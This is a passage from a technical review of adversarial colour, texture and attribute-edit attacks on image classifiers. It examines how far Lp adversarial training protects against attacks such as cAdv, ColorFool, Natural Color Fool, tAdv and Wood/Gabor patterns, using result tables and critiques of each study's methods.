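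Still, contrast could plausibly be a special case, because lowering it pulls every pixel towards the picture's average colour. If contrast drops to 15%, a difference of 50 levels between a bird and the sky behind it shrinks to 7.5 levels. The network was trained to give the same answer when pixel values change by up to eight levels, which is now more than the difference between bird and sky. The better a network had learned to ignore such changes, the worse it would do at low contrast. Wu and colleagues don't test this idea, but if it is right, networks trained at a smaller radius should cope better with low contrast.

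Li and colleagues found a milder form of the same irregularity. Among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy accounts for 96% of the variation in accuracy on brightened images but 70% of the variation on images with altered contrast. Altering the contrast also reduced the models' robustness to noise by 32 points, compared with 18 points for the average change to the test images.

None of this applies directly to the contrast attack in the five-change test, which never scales values by less than 0.7. A difference of 50 levels therefore never falls below 35, which is still well outside the trained margin. Some other mechanism must explain why L-infinity-trained networks lose more accuracy than standard-trained ones under this attack. The obvious candidate is dependence on overall lightness, which the attack also changes. The average-colour experiment is consistent with this,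 because a picture's mean colour includes its lightness, but it doesn't separate the effects of lightness and hue.

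## Large recolourings of photographs: cAdv, ColorFool and Natural Color Fool

The attacks in this section make large colour changes that depend on what the picture shows. For example, an umbrella can turn from red to green while the road beneath it stays grey. ReColorAdv, by contrast, moves each colour only slightly, and the hue and brightness attacks apply one shift to the whole picture. Researchers have mostly tested the large recolourings on full-size ImageNet photographs.

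### How cAdv repaints a photograph

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, built their attack, cAdv, around an existing colourisation network, a program that adds plausible colours to black-and-white photographs. The network needs the lightness of every pixel, a few colour hints, and a mask marking where the hints apply. cAdv keeps a photograph's lightness, discards its colours, and searches for hints and a mask that lead the network to repaint the picture in a way that fools the classifier:

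$$\min_{M,\;X_{ab}}\; J\big(F(C(X_L,\,X_{ab},\,M)),\;t\big)$$

X_L is the lightness, X_ab the hints, M the mask, C the colourisation network and F the classifier. The loss J is small when the classifier gives a high probability to t, a wrong class chosen in advance. cAdv is therefore a targeted attack, and it is a white-box attack because the search follows the classifier's gradients. It runs like this:

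1. Convert the photograph to CIELAB, a colour space with one coordinate for lightness and two for colour (green to red, and blue to yellow).
2. Sort the pixels into eight clusters of similar colour.
3. Use the colourisation network to estimate how predictable each cluster's colour is. The network gives every pixel a probability for each possible colour, and the entropy of these probabilities is low when one colour is much likelier than the rest.
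4. Take 50 hints from the k clusters with the lowest average entropy, using the photograph's real colours.
5. Adjust the hints and the mask until the classifier outputs the target class and its confidence settles.

Roads are nearly always grey, so their colour has low entropy, while an umbrella could be almost any colour. The hints keep the road close to its real grey but don't constrain the umbrella's colour. The hints start at the real colours, but the search can change them, so a blue road is still possible.

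A larger k keeps more of the picture near its original colours, which limits the attack. Adding hints has a similar effect up to a point, but with 500 hints the search often produced unrealistic colours because it had to match all of them and fool the classifier at once.

Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the colourisation network itself, without any hints. The pictures looked unnatural, but their colours often matched the target class. When the target was a golf cart, the whole picture took on a green tint, and when it was a tench (a freshwater fish), a grey road turned blue. Like the average-colour experiments, this suggests that classifiers link certain colours with certain classes.

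The changes are far larger than those used in Lp training. With k = 4, the largest change to any value in a picture averages 0.448 (about 114 levels out of 255), nearly 29 times the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255.

### The test on an adversarially trained ResNet-152

Bhattad and colleagues optimised their pictures on a standard-trained ResNet-50, starting from photographs in ten ImageNet classes that the network had labelled correctly. They then tested the pictures on two larger networks, a standard-trained ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained one. The table gives the share of pictures that each network assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

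| Attack | ResNet-50 (the network attacked) | Ordinary ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative pixel attack | 100% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| cAdv, k = 1 | 100% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| cAdv, k = 2 | 99.9% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| cAdv, k = 4 | 99.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| cAdv, k = 8 | 99.8% | 6.5% | 10.0% |

In the last two columns, the ordinary ResNet-152 resisted cAdv's recolourings as well as the adversarially trained network did, so the defended network's success in stopping at least 80% of them can't be credited to adversarial training. Averaged over its four versions, cAdv succeeded 12.5% of the time on the ordinary network and 13.4% on the defended one. Most of the pictures failed because cAdv had fitted them to a different network.

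The low rates count only pictures classified as the attacker's chosen label, not other mistakes, so the ResNet-152's accuracy on the recoloured pictures is unknown. The caption of the results table calls the figures misclassification rates, but the text describes targeted attacks and identifies the table's 1.2% for Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation attack as a targeted success rate. An adversarially trained ImageNet classifier would also normally misclassify far more than 1.4% of unaltered photographs.

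A fair test would have run cAdv directly on the defended network. Bhattad and colleagues could have done this, since they had a copy of the network and the attack needs only its gradients. They also don't state the network's training radius. The sample may have been small, because a second pixel attack has exactly the same success rate as the first on each of the two ResNet-152s, which would be unlikely over thousands of pictures.

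The test does support a narrower finding, that cAdv's pictures transfer between networks far better than pixel noise does. Bhattad and colleagues credit the size and smoothness of the colour changes. (Their texture attack, tAdv, went through the same test.)

### Random trials and borrowed palettes

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) replaced the colourisation network with a few rules about which colours look natural. A segmentation network first finds any people, plants, sky and water in the photograph. The attack leaves the colours of people unchanged, keeps plants roughly between green and yellow, and keeps sky and water roughly between green and blue. Everything else can take any colour.

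ColorFool then draws a random colour shift for each region, leaves lightness unchanged, and checks whether the classifier's label has changed. If not, it tries again with larger shifts. Like Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, it is untargeted and needs only the classifier's output.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, took their colours from real photographs. They built a library with 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object or surface, such as cars or mountains. The attack picks one distribution at random for each kind of region in the picture and blends them, in proportion to area, into a target distribution H. It then recolours every pixel x in CIELAB by

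$$x' = T(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H \qquad\text{with}\qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^{\top}=\Sigma_H$$

where μ_x and μ_H are the average colours of the picture and the target, and Σ_x and Σ_H describe how their colours spread around those averages. T is a 3 by 3 matrix that stretches one spread into the other. With a single coordinate, T would just be the ratio of the two spreads. If a picture's lightness averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the target has 40 and 15, a pixel with lightness 70 becomes 40 + 1.5 × 10 = 55.

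The attack tries 50 random targets, keeps the most damaging one, and improves T with 15 gradient steps that may change each entry by at most 0.2. It repeats this ten times and keeps the best result.

Natural Color Fool uses the regions only to choose the target. It applies the same T and the same averages to every pixel, so a single rule recolours the whole picture, much like the hue and brightness shifts but with twelve adjustable numbers. Unlike cAdv and ColorFool, it can change lightness as well as colour, and L-infinity training seems to make classifiers more sensitive to lightness.

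### Recolourings made for Inception-v3

Yuan and colleagues ran several colour attacks on Inception-v3, a standard-trained classifier, and tested the resulting pictures on other networks. They report a 60.1% success rate against a ResNeXt trained to withstand pixel noise and conclude that even robust networks are vulnerable. But this network misclassified 19.8% of the unaltered photographs, and the 60.1% includes such mistakes.

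The next table gives accuracy on all 1,000 test photographs, calculated from their success rates. The figures in brackets are retained shares. "Hue and saturation" is Hosseini and Poovendran's random search.

| Network | Unaltered | ReColorAdv | cAdv | ColorFool | Hue and saturation | Natural Color Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 70.8% | 67.1% (95%) | 57.2% (81%) | 42.5% (60%) | 44.4% (63%) | 38.8% (55%) |
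| ResNeXt, adversarially trained, with denoising layers | 80.2% | 75.7% (94%) | 66.9% (83%) | 53.7% (67%) | 49.9% (62%) | 39.9% (50%) |
| ResNet-50, standard-trained | 92.5% | 84.1% (91%) | 79.2% (86%) | 74.7% (81%) | 63.5% (69%) | 52.3% (57%) |
| VGG-19, standard-trained | 88.6% | 80.1% (90%) | 76.6% (86%) | 68.2% (77%) | 54.2% (61%) | 42.3% (48%) |

These are transfer attacks, so none of the accuracies is a worst case. The comparison between networks is still useful, because all four were tested on pictures that the attacks had optimised for a fifth network. It measures how well each one classifies a fixed set of strangely coloured pictures.

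The adversarially trained networks retained slightly more of their accuracy than the standard-trained ones under ReColorAdv, a little less under cAdv and clearly less under ColorFool. There was no consistent difference under the other two attacks. This resembles the earlier results, in which L-infinity training helped against small, intricate colour changes but not against large, simple ones. The networks also differ in architecture, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the ColorFool gap is at least ten points whichever networks we compare.

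### Attacking L-infinity-trained networks directly

To study how visible such attacks are, Fazlija and colleagues ran six untargeted attacks on the leaderboard's Salman ResNet-50, which was L-infinity-trained with a radius of 4/255. Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. DiffAttack and ACA search a diffusion model's compressed representation of the picture for a version that fools the classifier. AdvPP samples pictures that are close in content to the original and likely to cause an error.

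The test pictures were 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy on this set is therefore 100% minus the success rate.

| Attack | Success rate | Accuracy on these pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation, 1,000 random trials | 14.2% | 85.8% |
| cAdv, k = 4 | 30.8% | 69.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 7.8% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 54.8% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 91.9% |
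| ACA | 42.8% | 57.2% |

L-infinity training appears to help against cAdv. The attack made a standard-trained ResNet-50 predict a chosen wrong class 99.8% of the time. It made the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 misclassify only 30.8% of pictures, even though causing any error is easier than causing a chosen one.

However, the pictures were unusually easy to classify. Fazlija and colleagues discarded photographs that showed several ImageNet objects, kept the five in each class that the network classified correctly with the highest confidence, and then removed any that looked edited. They did this so that an attack would not succeed just because a picture was borderline. That suits a study of visibility, but it makes the network look more robust than it is on ordinary photographs.

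The hue and saturation attack suggests how much this matters. The narrower ten-step search used by Hsiung and colleagues fooled a similar L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 on 46% of the ImageNet pictures it had classified correctly, while the random search succeeded on only 14.2% of the easy pictures. The search method could explain some of the gap, but the choice of pictures is probably the main reason.

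Because the pictures are easy, the success rate also can't be converted directly into accuracy on ImageNet as a whole. The Salman model has a clean accuracy of 64.0%. If cAdv succeeded equally often on all the pictures the model classifies correctly, accuracy under attack would be 44%, but the true figure is probably well below that.

Fazlija and colleagues also used settings that the original papers had chosen for standard-trained networks. A robust network may need a longer search, so 30.8% is a lower limit on cAdv's success rate. They didn't report the same attack on a standard-trained ResNet-50 using its own easiest pictures, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 99.8% to 30.8% is due to L-infinity training. Easy pictures alone seem unlikely to explain such a large drop, though.

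Natural Color Fool gives the opposite result, with no sign that L-infinity training helps. Yuan and colleagues' direct attacks on four standard-trained networks had success rates between 83.8% and 93.3%, counting initial mistakes as successes. If the pictures each network initially got wrong stayed wrong after the attack, the attack succeeded on about 80% to 92% of the rest. Its 92.2% success rate on the L-infinity-trained network is at the top of that range, even though the pictures were easier.

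cAdv and Natural Color Fool both make large changes, so size can't explain why one result is so different from the other. A likelier explanation is flexibility. cAdv can place patches of colour wherever they do most harm, and on a standard-trained network this freedom lets it reach almost any target class. L-infinity training may remove many of the weaknesses that such a search exploits. Natural Color Fool has only twelve numbers to adjust, but it can move a whole photograph to a combination of colours and lightness that neither kind of training prepared the network for.

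### ColorFool on CIFAR-10

Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked three versions of a ResNet-110 directly. The first had standard training. The second was trained with Prototype Conformity Loss, which pulls the internal features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. The third combined that loss with adversarial training on images from an iterative L-infinity attack. An attack counted as successful if it changed the network's predicted label, whether or not the original label was correct.

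| Training | Iterative pixel attack | Hue and saturation | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.9% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| Prototype loss | 56.0% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Prototype loss and adversarial training | 50.0% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The defences roughly halved the success rate of the pixel attack but did not reduce ColorFool's. Under the hue and saturation attack, the defended networks did worse than the standard one. Shamsabadi and colleagues don't give the training radius, and the prototype loss means this isn't an ordinary Lp-trained model. But adding adversarial training to the prototype loss raised the success rate of the hue and saturation attack from 89.6% to 96.6%, which agrees with the other evidence on whole-image shifts.

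ColorFool's rules about natural colours probably mattered little in this experiment, since a version without them fooled the most heavily defended network on 99.8% of pictures. When most colours are unrestricted and the pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, a random search will nearly always find a recolouring that changes the label. Success rates this close to 100% would also hide any benefit from training.

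### How the pictures looked to people

The papers on all three attacks describe the altered pictures as natural-looking, but they test this in different ways. Bhattad and colleagues showed online workers an original and an altered photograph for three seconds and asked which was real. Workers picked the cAdv picture 47.3% of the time when k was 4, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The evidence for ColorFool and Natural Color Fool was scores from NIMA, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a picture's quality. NIMA gave ColorFool's CIFAR-10 pictures slightly higher scores than the originals, so it evidently can't be relied on to detect an odd colour scheme.

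Fazlija and colleagues instead showed each participant 50 real photographs and 50 altered by the same attack. Participants rated them one at a time, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real".

| Attack | Participants | Average rating, altered pictures | Average rating, real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation | 74 | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 61 | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | −1.69 | 1.03 |
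| DiffAttack | 50 | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 50 | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 50 | −1.16 | 0.72 |

An attack counted as imperceptible if the two averages differed by no more than 0.2 points, and none met this threshold. Even for AdvPP, which fooled the network least often, the difference was 1.1 points. Natural Color Fool fooled the network most often and had the lowest rating. It nevertheless ranked first when Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic measures of image quality, which is a good reason not to use such measures in place of human judgements.

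cAdv went from nearly undetectable in one study to obvious in the other. The tasks differed, since the later participants had received instructions on spotting edited pictures and had passed a test on it. The networks under attack differed too. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a robust network may force an attack to make more conspicuous changes, though they also raise the possibility that the earlier papers chose flattering examples. If the robust network is the reason, L-infinity training has a benefit that success rates miss, because it makes the attacker's work easier to see. Having people rate cAdv pictures made for a standard-trained ResNet-50, under the same instructions, would test this.

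A picture can look edited and still clearly show a lizard. Neither study asked people to name the object, so the low ratings don't measure how often recolouring changed the correct label.

### Training on colour and noise together

Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, compared nine defences under five colour attacks and two kinds of Lp noise. They trained most of the models, including the TRADES model, on all seven attacks rather than on Lp noise alone. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-34 TRADES model scored 51.5% under ReColorAdv and 21.8% under L-infinity noise, while the Lp-trained TRADES models in the earlier experiments scored about 60% and over 50%, respectively. Differences in architecture and attack settings may explain part of the gap. Because the *TaFD* model was trained on colour attacks, its 51.5% is not evidence that robustness to noise carries over to colour.

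Of the nine defences, only PUAT and FACE kept their own training methods, and neither method is ordinary Lp training. PUAT, which trains on adversarial pictures from a generative model, had 25.5% accuracy under L-infinity noise on CIFAR-10, but only 7.1% under ReColorAdv and 3.5% under hue and saturation changes. So some resistance to noise doesn't always bring resistance to ReColorAdv, at least when it comes from something other than ordinary Lp training.

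Xie and colleagues also argue mathematically that robustness to noise conflicts with robustness to colour changes. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For very small changes measured in L2, the harm noise can do is proportional to the length of g, and the harm a colour change can do is proportional to the part of g that lies along the colour directions. To classify well, the network must also respond to some useful feature, represented by a direction u, so the product of g and u must reach a certain value C.

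Suppose there are only two directions, colour and shape, with u = (3, 4) and C = 1. The shortest gradient that satisfies the requirement is (0.12, 0.16), with length 0.20, so the network least sensitive to noise still responds to colour. If a network ignores colour, the colour component of its gradient must be zero. The shortest gradient it can have is then (0, 0.25), which makes it 25% more sensitive to noise than the first network.

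This proves that no network can be best at both when the useful feature partly involves colour, but not that Lp training makes colour robustness worse than standard training does. The colour part of g cannot be longer than g itself, so training that shortens g also limits the harm from tiny colour changes. The argument doesn't apply to large recolourings, because it holds only for changes small enough that the gradient stays nearly constant.

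The experiments show a trade-off among jointly trained networks. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 trained with RAMP reached 25.5% accuracy under L-infinity noise, the same as a network that Xie and colleagues trained on that noise alone. The RAMP network's accuracy was 14.4% under ReColorAdv and 2.9% under ACE, which applies a colour filter to the whole picture. Training on the average of the losses from all seven attacks instead gave 7.3% under noise and 30.3% under ACE.

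## Changes of texture: tAdv and optimised patterns

A texture attack gives surfaces a new pattern, such as fur or wood grain, without moving the objects. These patterns are usually finer than the colour patches of cAdv or ColorFool, so they are closer to the noise that Lp-trained classifiers have learned to withstand. Lp training seems to help against some of them, but the evidence comes mostly from simple drawn patterns because tAdv, which copies textures from real photographs, has had only a weak test.

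### Texture as correlations between feature maps

Each layer of an image network contains many filters, and each filter responds to one kind of pattern. Its responses at every position in the picture form a feature map. To describe a texture, researchers multiply two feature maps position by position and add up the products. Doing this for every pair of maps gives the Gram matrix:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_p f_{i,p}\,f_{j,p}$$

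Suppose a picture has four positions, and a filter for stripes responds with 1 at the first two and 0 at the others. If a filter for yellow responds the same way, their entry in the matrix is 2, and the picture contains yellow stripes. If the yellow filter responds only at the other two positions, the entry is 0. Shuffling the positions changes neither result, so the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where. *Global Texture Enhancement for Fake Face Detection in the Wild* (2020) describes it as a summary that discards a picture's layout and content.

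### How tAdv borrows a texture

Bhattad and colleagues published tAdv together with cAdv. It changes the pixels of a picture I until its texture resembles that of a second picture, S, and the classifier F outputs a chosen wrong class t:

$$\min_I\;\alpha\,L_{\text{texture}}(I,S)+\beta\,J\big(F(I),t\big)$$

J is the usual classification loss. The texture loss sums the squared differences between the two pictures' Gram matrices, computed by a separate network, VGG-19. These are cross-layer matrices, which pair the maps of one layer with enlarged maps from the next, coarser one. Bhattad and colleagues found that cross-layer matrices gave more natural pictures than single-layer ones. They also divide each squared difference by a measure of how much the entries of I's matrix vary, which helps keep the picture from looking like a painting.

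The attack runs like this:

1. Among pictures of the target class, find the one whose features are closest to those of the original. This is the texture source. Random sources also fool the classifier, but they leave visible marks.
2. Start from the original picture and take 14 small steps that lower the combined loss. This is one round.
3. Stop there, or run up to three rounds and stop once the classifier gives the target class a probability above 0.9.

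Unlike ordinary style transfer, tAdv has no term that preserves the picture's content, and relies on the small number of steps to keep the picture recognisable. Its strength therefore depends on the number of rounds and on the texture weight α, which Bhattad and colleagues set between 150 and 1,000. The classification weight β is at most 0.001 in their recommended range, so most of the change comes from the texture term.

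The tAdv paper reports that changing texture alone can be enough to fool a classifier. With the texture weight α at 500 and the classification weight β at 0, the attack reportedly made a standard-trained ResNet-50 output the target class 99.6% of the time. This is hard to believe, because with β = 0 the attack uses no information about ResNet-50. Pictures made that way should fool a similar network about as often, yet tAdv's pictures rarely fooled a ResNet-152. A copying error seems likely, because three of the four success rates for β = 0 match those for β = 0.0001 to two decimals. The fourth, for α = 250, is 25.0% with β = 0 and 99.9% with β = 0.0001.

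### tAdv on the adversarially trained ResNet-152

Bhattad and colleagues gave tAdv the same targeted transfer test as cAdv, so these success rates also say little about the worst case.

| Texture weight and rounds | Average largest change (0 to 1 scale) | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on ordinary ResNet-152 | Success on adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250, one round | 0.198 | 99.0% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
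| 250, three rounds | 0.258 | 100% | 15.2% | 4.6% |
| 1,000, one round | 0.237 | 99.9% | 19.1% | 5.6% |
| 1,000, three rounds | 0.315 | 100% | 22.3% | 6.9% |

Another part of the paper gives 98.0% instead of 99.0% for the weakest setting on ResNet-50.

Even the weakest setting changes some pixel value by about 50 levels out of 255, nearly 13 times the usual ImageNet radius. Increasing the texture weight and running more rounds both helped the images transfer. In the realism test used for cAdv, workers mistook the altered image for the real one slightly less often at the strongest setting (40.6%) than at the weakest (43.3%).

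cAdv succeeded on 10.0% to 19.4% of pictures on the adversarially trained network, so tAdv's 2.1% to 6.9% is clearly lower. The ordinary ResNet-152 makes the contrast more informative. On average, cAdv did about equally well on both ResNet-152s, whereas tAdv succeeded 16.9% of the time on the ordinary one and 4.8% on the defended one. Adversarial training therefore seems to have blocked most of the textures that would otherwise have transferred, which it didn't do for colours. It remains possible that the defended network gave many of these pictures some other wrong label.

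### Fine patterns against smooth ones

Bhattad and colleagues describe tAdv's changes as mainly high-frequency, varying over short distances, whereas cAdv's are smooth. tAdv might therefore fail on the defended network because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine patterns. Bhattad and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis.

The size of the changes can't fully explain the difference. The strongest tAdv setting has a larger average L2 norm than the mildest version of cAdv (0.080 against 0.059 on the paper's scale), and it transferred to the ordinary ResNet-152 more than three times as often. But it succeeded less often on the defended network, at 6.9% against 10.0%.

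In the same paper, Bhattad and colleagues also passed the pictures through filters that remove fine detail, which gives some indirect evidence about frequency. If tAdv relied on the finest detail, filtering should have hurt it more than cAdv. JPEG compression did hurt tAdv more, leaving it with a success rate of 31% to 36%, compared with 38% to 52% for cAdv. But after light smoothing over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, tAdv still succeeded 51% to 59% of the time and cAdv only 32% to 36%, so tAdv's texture must survive at scales coarser than a pixel or two. A direct test would split tAdv's changes into fine and coarse parts and try each part on both ResNet-152s.

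### A related attack with full access

There seems to be no published result for tAdv optimised directly on an Lp-trained classifier, so nobody knows how much accuracy such a classifier would keep. The nearest substitute is a style attack by Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*. It changes the mean μ and the spread σ of each feature map B in an inner layer of VGG-19:

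$$B'=\sigma'\,\frac{B-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu'$$

The peaks and dips of each map stay in the same places, but the map as a whole becomes stronger, weaker or more varied. A second network, trained on pairs of pictures from the same class, turns the altered maps back into a picture. The attack searches for values of μ′ and σ′ that fool the classifier. The mean and spread of a map determine its diagonal entry in the Gram matrix, so this attack alters part of what tAdv copies.

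The attack cut the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier adversarially trained on pixel changes to 1.25%, so almost none of the classifier's robustness carried over. However, Xu and colleagues point out that the attack also changes colours and lighting, so texture may not have been the main cause. The result is still a reason not to treat tAdv's low transfer rates as evidence of safety.

### Wood grain and Gabor noise

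*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) gives white-box results for simpler textures. The figures below are from the 2023 revision. The original version (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used a score calibrated across attack strengths, which is not an accuracy.

Each of their attacks is a small drawing program A with adjustable settings δ. Projected gradient descent changes the settings instead of the pixels:

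$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(A(x,\delta)),\,y\big)$$

The Wood attack starts from the function sin √(u² + v²), where u and v are a pixel's distances from a centre point, which gives concentric rings when plotted over the picture. The attack adjusts u and v, which bends the rings until they resemble wood grain, and overlays them on the photograph. On ImageNet it takes 80 steps, and no setting may change by more than 0.05.

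The Gabor attack covers the image with many small patches of stripes that fade at the edges. It starts from a grid of mostly zeros, in which each non-zero entry places a patch. The attack optimises the grid's values over 100 steps, with a limit of 0.04. This limit applies to the grid's values rather than to pixel changes, so it can't be compared with a pixel radius.

The patterns rarely hide the subject. In a multiple-choice test, people correctly labelled 91.4% of the Wood pictures and 93.4% of the Gabor pictures, compared with 95.4% of unaltered ones. The original labels are therefore a fair standard for these pictures, but most of the colour experiments do not establish this for theirs.

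The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at the middle of three strengths. The attacks are untargeted.

| Network and training | Clean | L-infinity noise, 4/255 | Wood | Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 23.9% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-50, L2 radius 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 19.4% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 47.9% | 12.8% |
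| ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 47.2% | 19.5% |
| Swin-base, standard | 85.3% | 0.0% | 24.6% | 32.0% |

Among the ResNet-50s, Lp training clearly helped against Wood. The L-infinity-trained network kept 44% of its clean accuracy and the L2-trained one 35%, compared with 8% for the standard-trained one. All three failed almost completely against Gabor.

Swin-base, a newer architecture, did slightly better under Wood with standard training than both Lp-trained ResNet-50s. It also had the best Gabor score in the table, although noise of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. The table has no standard-trained ConvNeXt-base or ViT-base, so we can't tell how much of the 47% or 48% that the L-infinity-trained versions scored under Wood comes from their training.

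Kaufmann and colleagues also tested patterns optimised on one network against three others, using 1,000 pictures. The transferred Wood patterns lowered accuracy no more than random ones did. An L-infinity-trained Swin-small, for example, scored 63.4% under random wood grain and 65.0% to 65.8% under grain optimised on other networks. Its accuracy fell to 42.3% when the attack had full access to the network.

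### The same patterns on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues report only averages over eight attacks. Dai and colleagues give separate accuracies for Wood and Gabor at the same medium limits, and include networks trained on other distortions. "Elastic" is a version of the spatial distortion StAdv.

| Training | Clean | Wood | Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise, 8/255 | 85.5% | 64.2% | 68.9% |
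| L2 noise, 0.5 | 91.1% | 70.9% | 66.9% |
| Wood | 93.6% | 93.0% | 18.5% |
| Gabor | 94.1% | 18.0% | 92.4% |
| Elastic | 94.1% | 72.9% | 25.4% |
| Snow | 95.9% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

Training on one pattern gave little protection against the other, while the L-infinity and L2 trained networks withstood both fairly well and about equally. Against ReColorAdv, however, L2 training with the same radius of 0.5 gave much less protection than L-infinity training.

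The table has no standard-trained network, but one tested by Kaufmann and colleagues on CIFAR-10 averaged 7.4% over the eight attacks. It therefore can't have scored above 59.2% on any one attack, even with zero on the other seven, and every Lp-trained score in the table is higher than that. The comparison is uncertain because Dai and colleagues seem to have used weaker versions of the attacks. Their L-infinity-trained network averages 51% over the eight, against about 40% for similar networks in the original benchmark. Still, Lp training probably helps against both patterns on CIFAR-10.

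The Wood scores may also be too high. The benchmark's CIFAR-10 settings for Wood are 70 steps of 0.000625, so with ordinary L-infinity steps no optimised value can change by more than 0.044, although the limit is 0.05. On ImageNet, the steps add up to eight times the limit. If Dai and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 settings, a longer search could find grain that lowers accuracy further.

### Whether texture preference predicts these results

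Many researchers have found that standard-trained ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. When a picture combines one object's shape with another's texture, these networks tend to name the texture, while people name the shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) calls the first preference texture-biased and the second shape-biased. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the finding that these networks rely heavily on texture.

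Lp-trained networks seem to rely less on texture than networks trained without attacks. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* tested ResNet-18s on stylised pictures, which keep the shapes of the originals but have the textures of paintings. The table gives each network's accuracy on pictures it had classified correctly before they were stylised.

| Training | Stylised Caltech-256 | Stylised Tiny ImageNet |
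|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| Standard, stopped early | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| L-infinity, smallest radius (1) | 22.1% | 18.3% |
| L-infinity, largest radius (8) | 19.8% | 18.8% |
| L2, smallest radius (4) | 22.5% | 21.1% |
| L2, largest radius (12) | 20.1% | 19.3% |

The early-stopped network's clean accuracy was close to that of some Lp-trained networks, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) similarly found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks respond more to larger structures and less to fine texture. But this change may be limited, because *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that the hidden neurons of such networks aren't strongly biased towards either shape or texture, and mostly detect simple, low-level features.

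Adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones against Wood, against tAdv's transferred images, and probably against both patterns on CIFAR-10, but hardly any better against Gabor on ImageNet. This counts against the explanation that weaker reliance on texture protects them, since that should help against every texture attack.

If Lp-trained networks do better because they rely less on texture, they should also do better against random patterns. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResNet-50s with random attack settings, but reported only an average over all eight attacks, most of which aren't textures. The standard-trained network scored 55.2%, the L2-trained one 43.2% and the L-infinity-trained one 40.6%. They kept similar shares of their clean accuracy, at 73%, 77% and 74% respectively. The large advantage of Lp training appears only when the attack optimises its settings. This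 suggests that Lp training mainly makes a network harder to fool by gradient search, and that a weaker preference for texture explains at most part of the advantage.

The effect of the training radius fits this interpretation. On stylised pictures, networks trained at the smallest radii did about as well as those trained at the largest. Under the eight optimised attacks, average accuracy kept rising with the radius, from 7.9% to 10.0% when the L-infinity radius went from 4/255 to 8/255, and from 12.2% to 13.9% when the L2 radius went from 3 to 5.

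Reducing texture preference without Lp training gives mixed results too. *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one also trained on stylised pictures. The second was more accurate under attacks that erased edges or added false ones, but 6 points less accurate under another attack on the same edge detector.

A better test would take networks trained at a series of radii and measure each one's accuracy on stylised pictures, under random wood grain and under optimised wood grain. If texture preference matters, accuracy on stylised pictures and under random grain should rise together. If Lp training mostly defeats the search for a harmful pattern, only accuracy under optimised grain should keep rising with the radius.

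## Attribute edits made with generative models

An attribute edit changes one nameable feature of a picture, such as a person's hair colour or glasses, and leaves the rest roughly unchanged. The attacker makes the edit by adjusting the settings of a generator (a network that outputs pictures), which redraws the photograph, rather than by changing pixels directly.

Most of the experiments attack networks that decide whether a face is a man's or a woman's, which of ten people it belongs to, or whether two photographs show the same person. Their accuracies can't be compared with CIFAR-10 or ImageNet figures, because random guessing scores 50% on the gender task. Only one of the face studies below tests an Lp-trained classifier, apparently on about 30 photographs.

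### Following the loss back to a setting

PGD computes how the classifier's loss would change with each pixel. If a generator drew the picture, the attacker can carry the calculation one stage further and find how the loss would change with the generator's settings. For a single setting a, such as the strength of the glasses, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\sum_p\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{x}_p}\,\frac{\partial \tilde{x}_p}{\partial a}$$

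where each x̃ₚ is one colour value of the redrawn picture. Suppose that raising a brightens one value at a rate of 0.3 and darkens another at a rate of 0.1, and that the loss rises with these values at rates of 2 and 4. The loss then rises with a at a rate of 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.2, so slightly stronger glasses make a mistake slightly more likely. The attacker raises a, has the generator redraw the face, and repeats. A noise attack would have brightened both values. The attribute attack can't, because no setting of the glasses does that.

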